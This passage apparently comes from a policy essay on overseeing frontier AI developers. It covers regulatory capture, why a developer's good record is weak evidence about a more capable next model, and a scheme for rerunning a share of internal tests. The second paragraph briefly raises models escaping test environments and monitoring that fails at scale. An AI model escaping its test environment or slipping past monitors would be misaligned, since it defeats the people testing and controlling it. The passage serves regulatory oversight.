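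Capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent in such a small field. Developers employ many of the people who understand the technology, and a few evaluators depend on developers for access. The FAA could take back Boeing's power to certify planes because it had inspectors who could do the work. A government that relied entirely on private evaluators would have no inspectors of its own to take over.

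The most serious difficulty is that the next model may be more capable than any model in the record. A model that never escaped from its test environment may have lacked the skill to do so, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a more skilled successor will behave. Evidence about the company stays relevant for longer, but it also weakens. A monitoring team that coped with ten agents may fail with hundreds, and a company that disclosed its problems when disclosure did it little harm may not do so when the resulting delay would let a competitor launch first.

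A regulator should therefore test every new frontier model for the most dangerous capabilities, however good the developer's record is. The FDA reached a similar conclusion about devices that pose far smaller risks. The record can determine how much of the developer's other testing the regulator repeats. For example, the regulator might rerun 10 of every 100 internal tests for a developer whose past reports have proved accurate, and 50 for one that has hidden an incident. If the reruns contradict the results of a developer with a good record, the regulator should move it to the higher rate at once.
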